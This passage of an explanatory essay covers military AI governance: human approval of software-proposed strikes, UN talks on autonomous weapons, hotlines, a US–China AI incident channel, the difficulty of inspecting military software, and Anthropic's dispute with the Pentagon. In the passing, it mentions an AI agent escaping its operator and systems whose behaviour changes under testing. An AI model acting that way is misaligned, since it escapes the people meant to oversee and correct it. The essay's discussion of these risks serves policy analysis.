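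Human approval restrains a machine only if people sometimes reject its proposals, and for good reasons. Several people approved the strike on the school at Minab. Suppose 10% of the targets that software proposes are wrong, and reviewers reject 2% of all proposals. Even if every rejection is correct, the reviewers catch only one error in five, and about 8% of the strikes they approve are mistakes. A military's rejection rate is therefore better evidence of human control than the number of signatures on each strike.

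Speed weakens approval further. The political scientist Denise Garcia, in *AI in military decision-making*, warns that leaders in a nuclear crisis may feel compelled to authorise responses in advance, before they understand the situation. They would then be approving a general rule instead of a specific strike. A stricter standard could limit how many targets one person reviews in an hour and require the reviewer to consult a source that the software did not use. Both requirements would slow a military down, so a military in an arms race may resist them.

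### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In September 2026 they agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, a first step towards treaty talks, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

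The members met again in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for the review conference they hold every five years. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describe the rival proposals.

| Who | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing without human control |
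| The conference's chair | Negotiate a binding protocol within two years |
| Britain, France and Germany | Negotiate, but leave open whether the result is binding |
| United States | Spend up to five years on a non-binding agreement |
| Agreed outcome | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over 2027 and 2028 |

Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so the conference never formally adopted an agenda. According to Tariq Rauf, a former official of the UN's nuclear agency, Russia also insisted on dropping the words "prohibitions and restrictions" from the outcome (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

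The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating a binding instrument. Its disappointment seems more justified than Nakamitsu's optimism, because the states that diluted the text in November will still have a veto in 2028.

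In October 2026, 163 states voted for negotiations on autonomous weapons at the committee stage of the UN General Assembly. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons*, 2026). Support has held steady since 2023, when the first such resolution won 164 votes. But voting for negotiations does not commit a state to signing a treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement (Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026). No state can veto a General Assembly resolution, but these resolutions are not binding.

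Voluntary statements are losing support too. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the text of the first international summit on responsible military AI in The Hague in 2023. Only about 35 countries backed "Pathways to Action", the document from the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026, and neither the United States nor China did, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, which summarises an article by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn.

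### The arguments over a ban

In Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, argues that a machine should never make the decision to kill a person. Machines cannot understand the value of a life or judge context as people can, he says, and nobody can hold an object accountable. He also says that states have a duty to keep lethal weapons away from unauthorised users, and that banning autonomous weapons that target people is the most effective way to do so. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict, and would restrict the rest.

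The United States set out the opposing case in a paper for the conference, which the Bulgarian news site Actualno summarised from Newsweek's report. The US argued that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons and that nobody has shown them to be inherently indiscriminate or excessively harmful. It said that states could adopt non-binding rules sooner than a treaty and update them as technology changes, and that everyone would follow the same rules, whereas a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. It also argued that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, so obstructing them would defeat the convention's humanitarian purpose.

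No government has published the strike records needed to test the American claim about civilians. Such records would not settle Türk's main objection, which would apply even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. The two sides are closer on defensive weapons. The ICRC's proposal would allow automatic guns that shoot down missiles, and these guns are the best evidence that autonomy can protect people.

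Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the CCW, without the states that object. Canada did this with anti-personnel mines after talks under the CCW produced only weak limits in 1996. Most of the world joined the resulting treaty, and exports of these mines almost stopped, though the United States, Russia and China never signed. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty after Russia invaded Ukraine, because they did not want to give up a weapon that Russia still uses. They would probably be as wary of a ban on autonomous weapons that Russia had not joined.

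A ban designed to protect people would also do little to prevent a flash war. Uncrewed ships that fire at each other do not target people, but automatic retaliation between them could start a larger conflict.

### Hotlines and rules for close encounters

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct teleprinter link in 1963. During the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked a US Navy ship, the Liberty, and the United States used the link to tell Moscow that American aircraft heading towards the fighting were going to help the ship. Without the message, Soviet leaders might have thought that the United States was joining the war. India and Pakistan also used a military hotline to arrange their ceasefire on 10 May 2025.

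A hotline helps only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. A call is also too slow for fighting between automated forces, which could escalate before leaders agreed to stop it.

Rules agreed in advance apply without anyone having to make a call. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships harassed each other at close range and sometimes collided. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 required both navies to keep clear of each other's formations, to signal their intentions, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The navies exchanged information about collisions and met every year to discuss complaints. Officers on both sides credited the agreement with making encounters safer. It did not stop deliberate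 acts, such as the Soviet ramming of two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988.

The agreement is a useful model for AI because each captain could see whether the other was obeying, so it required no inspections, and it did not limit the number of ships. In 2021 Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Uncrewed ships might have to identify themselves, keep a minimum distance and avoid pointing targeting radars at other vessels. States could also announce where their defences were operating automatically. A rival would not need to read a drone ship's code to see whether it kept its distance.

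These rules would reduce the chance of a mistaken first shot. They would do less once shooting had started, unless the states also agreed that their software would pause after an exchange and wait for a person to decide what to do next. A rival could not tell whether such a pause existed until it was needed, and a side that wrongly relied on it would lose ships.

### The Trump–Xi channel

The United States and China began talking about AI in November 2023, after their presidents met, according to Fudan University. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but the delegations were badly matched because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

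In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents and created a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said the two militaries would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Global Issues describes the American proposal as a way for each country to warn the other about AI incidents that could threaten national security.

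Trump ruled out going further, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to share technology while it was ahead. The channel therefore addresses accidents and misunderstandings but not the race.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days earlier, the United States had restricted remote access to advanced chips, a move China opposed. It is unclear whether the incident channel is working yet.

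Someone also has to decide what to send through the channel. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to test models, set thresholds and follow up, the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process". The public wording does not define an incident, so the term might cover an AI agent that escaped its operator, a faulty military drone, or both.

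Each side would also use the channel to make claims that the other could not verify. Suppose American officials think an attack by a Chinese AI agent is equally likely to be accidental or deliberate, and Beijing then calls it an accident. If China would always say this after a real accident, and half the time after a deliberate attack, the message would raise the chance that it was an accident only from 50% to 67%. If China could also supply technical logs, and could fake them convincingly after only 5% of deliberate attacks, the chance would rise to 95%. The two countries would therefore gain more from the channel if they agreed beforehand what evidence to exchange.

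### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

Nuclear treaties worked partly because inspectors could count and measure weapons. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that inspectors could tell them apart without opening them or learning their secrets. The inspectors measured neutrons, and the readings differed because the missiles carried different arrangements of warheads.

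Inspectors have no equivalent measurement for AI. Researchers cannot yet look inside a neural network and prove what it will do. A state can copy software in seconds and replace it after the inspectors leave. The same drone can run a program that waits for approval or one that does not. A state also has good reason to hide its code, because a rival that studied the code could build decoys to fool the system.

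Software updates make inspection even harder. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 inspections a year before it expired in February 2026. At that rate, a military that updated its software every month would face only one or two inspections per version, even if it used the same version everywhere.

| Proposal | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
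|---|---|---|
| Records of who owns advanced chips and how they use them | Large data centres and training runs | Small models on cheap drones |
| On-site testing in scenarios that inspectors choose | How the system behaves that day | Software installed later, or behaviour that changes under test |
| Shared incident reports | Faults that a state admits | Faults that it hides |
| Checks on visible hardware, such as a receiver for an abort command | Whether an operator could intervene | Whether anyone would |

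Chip records are useful for monitoring a race to superintelligence, which needs huge data centres, but they would do little about cheap drones such as Russia's V2U. On-site testing could catch gross faults, such as a system that fires on a civilian aircraft's signal, but it cannot show that a fault is rare. Hardware checks are the crudest method and perhaps the most useful for drones. Ukrainian investigators in Zaporizhzhia could see that the drones had no antenna for receiving commands, regardless of what their software did.

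Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for treaties that limit military AI, and suggest starting with confidence-building measures, in which states share information to reduce risk. Incident reports are the easiest of these to adopt. Airlines and their regulators already share accident findings across borders, and a military could report that its software had mistaken a friendly jet for a missile without handing over the software. But an enemy would also learn from the report what fools the weapon, so states would probably share only faults they had already fixed.

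### When a company refuses

AI companies can restrict how militaries use AI by refusing to supply it. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that AI companies allow any lawful use, and it gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

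Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and surveillance law did not yet account for what AI can do. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use, but that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on military operations. Both sides have a point, since a company does not answer to voters, and the Pentagon was asking Anthropic to trust rules that the Pentagon could largely change by itself.

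President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to switch. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", which restricts defence contractors from using its products in military work. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law. The Pentagon continued to replace Claude despite the California ruling.

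The refusal did not stop the military from getting AI, since eight other companies agreed in May to supply its classified networks. Palantir also took over Google's work on Project Maven after Google left in 2018. If nine companies could each do the job and each independently had an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all nine would refuse would be about 13%. Armies can also download capable open models without asking anyone, and the drones most likely to choose their own targets do not need a large language model.

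One company's refusal can still cause delay. Moving classified work off Claude took at least seven months, and a delay is more useful if the government spends it testing the replacement. Refusal matters most when the company has something its competitors cannot match. It has little effect on uses the company accepts, and Anthropic had accepted most military uses, including Claude's work in Maven.

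Companies could have more influence if they adopted the same limits. Geiss's institute at the UN is drafting voluntary guidelines for companies that design military AI, Global Issues reported. The limits would need precise wording. Hours after Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon, part of which it has published. The published part bars the use of OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control, but Directive 3000.09, the main policy on the subject, does not require a person to approve each target.
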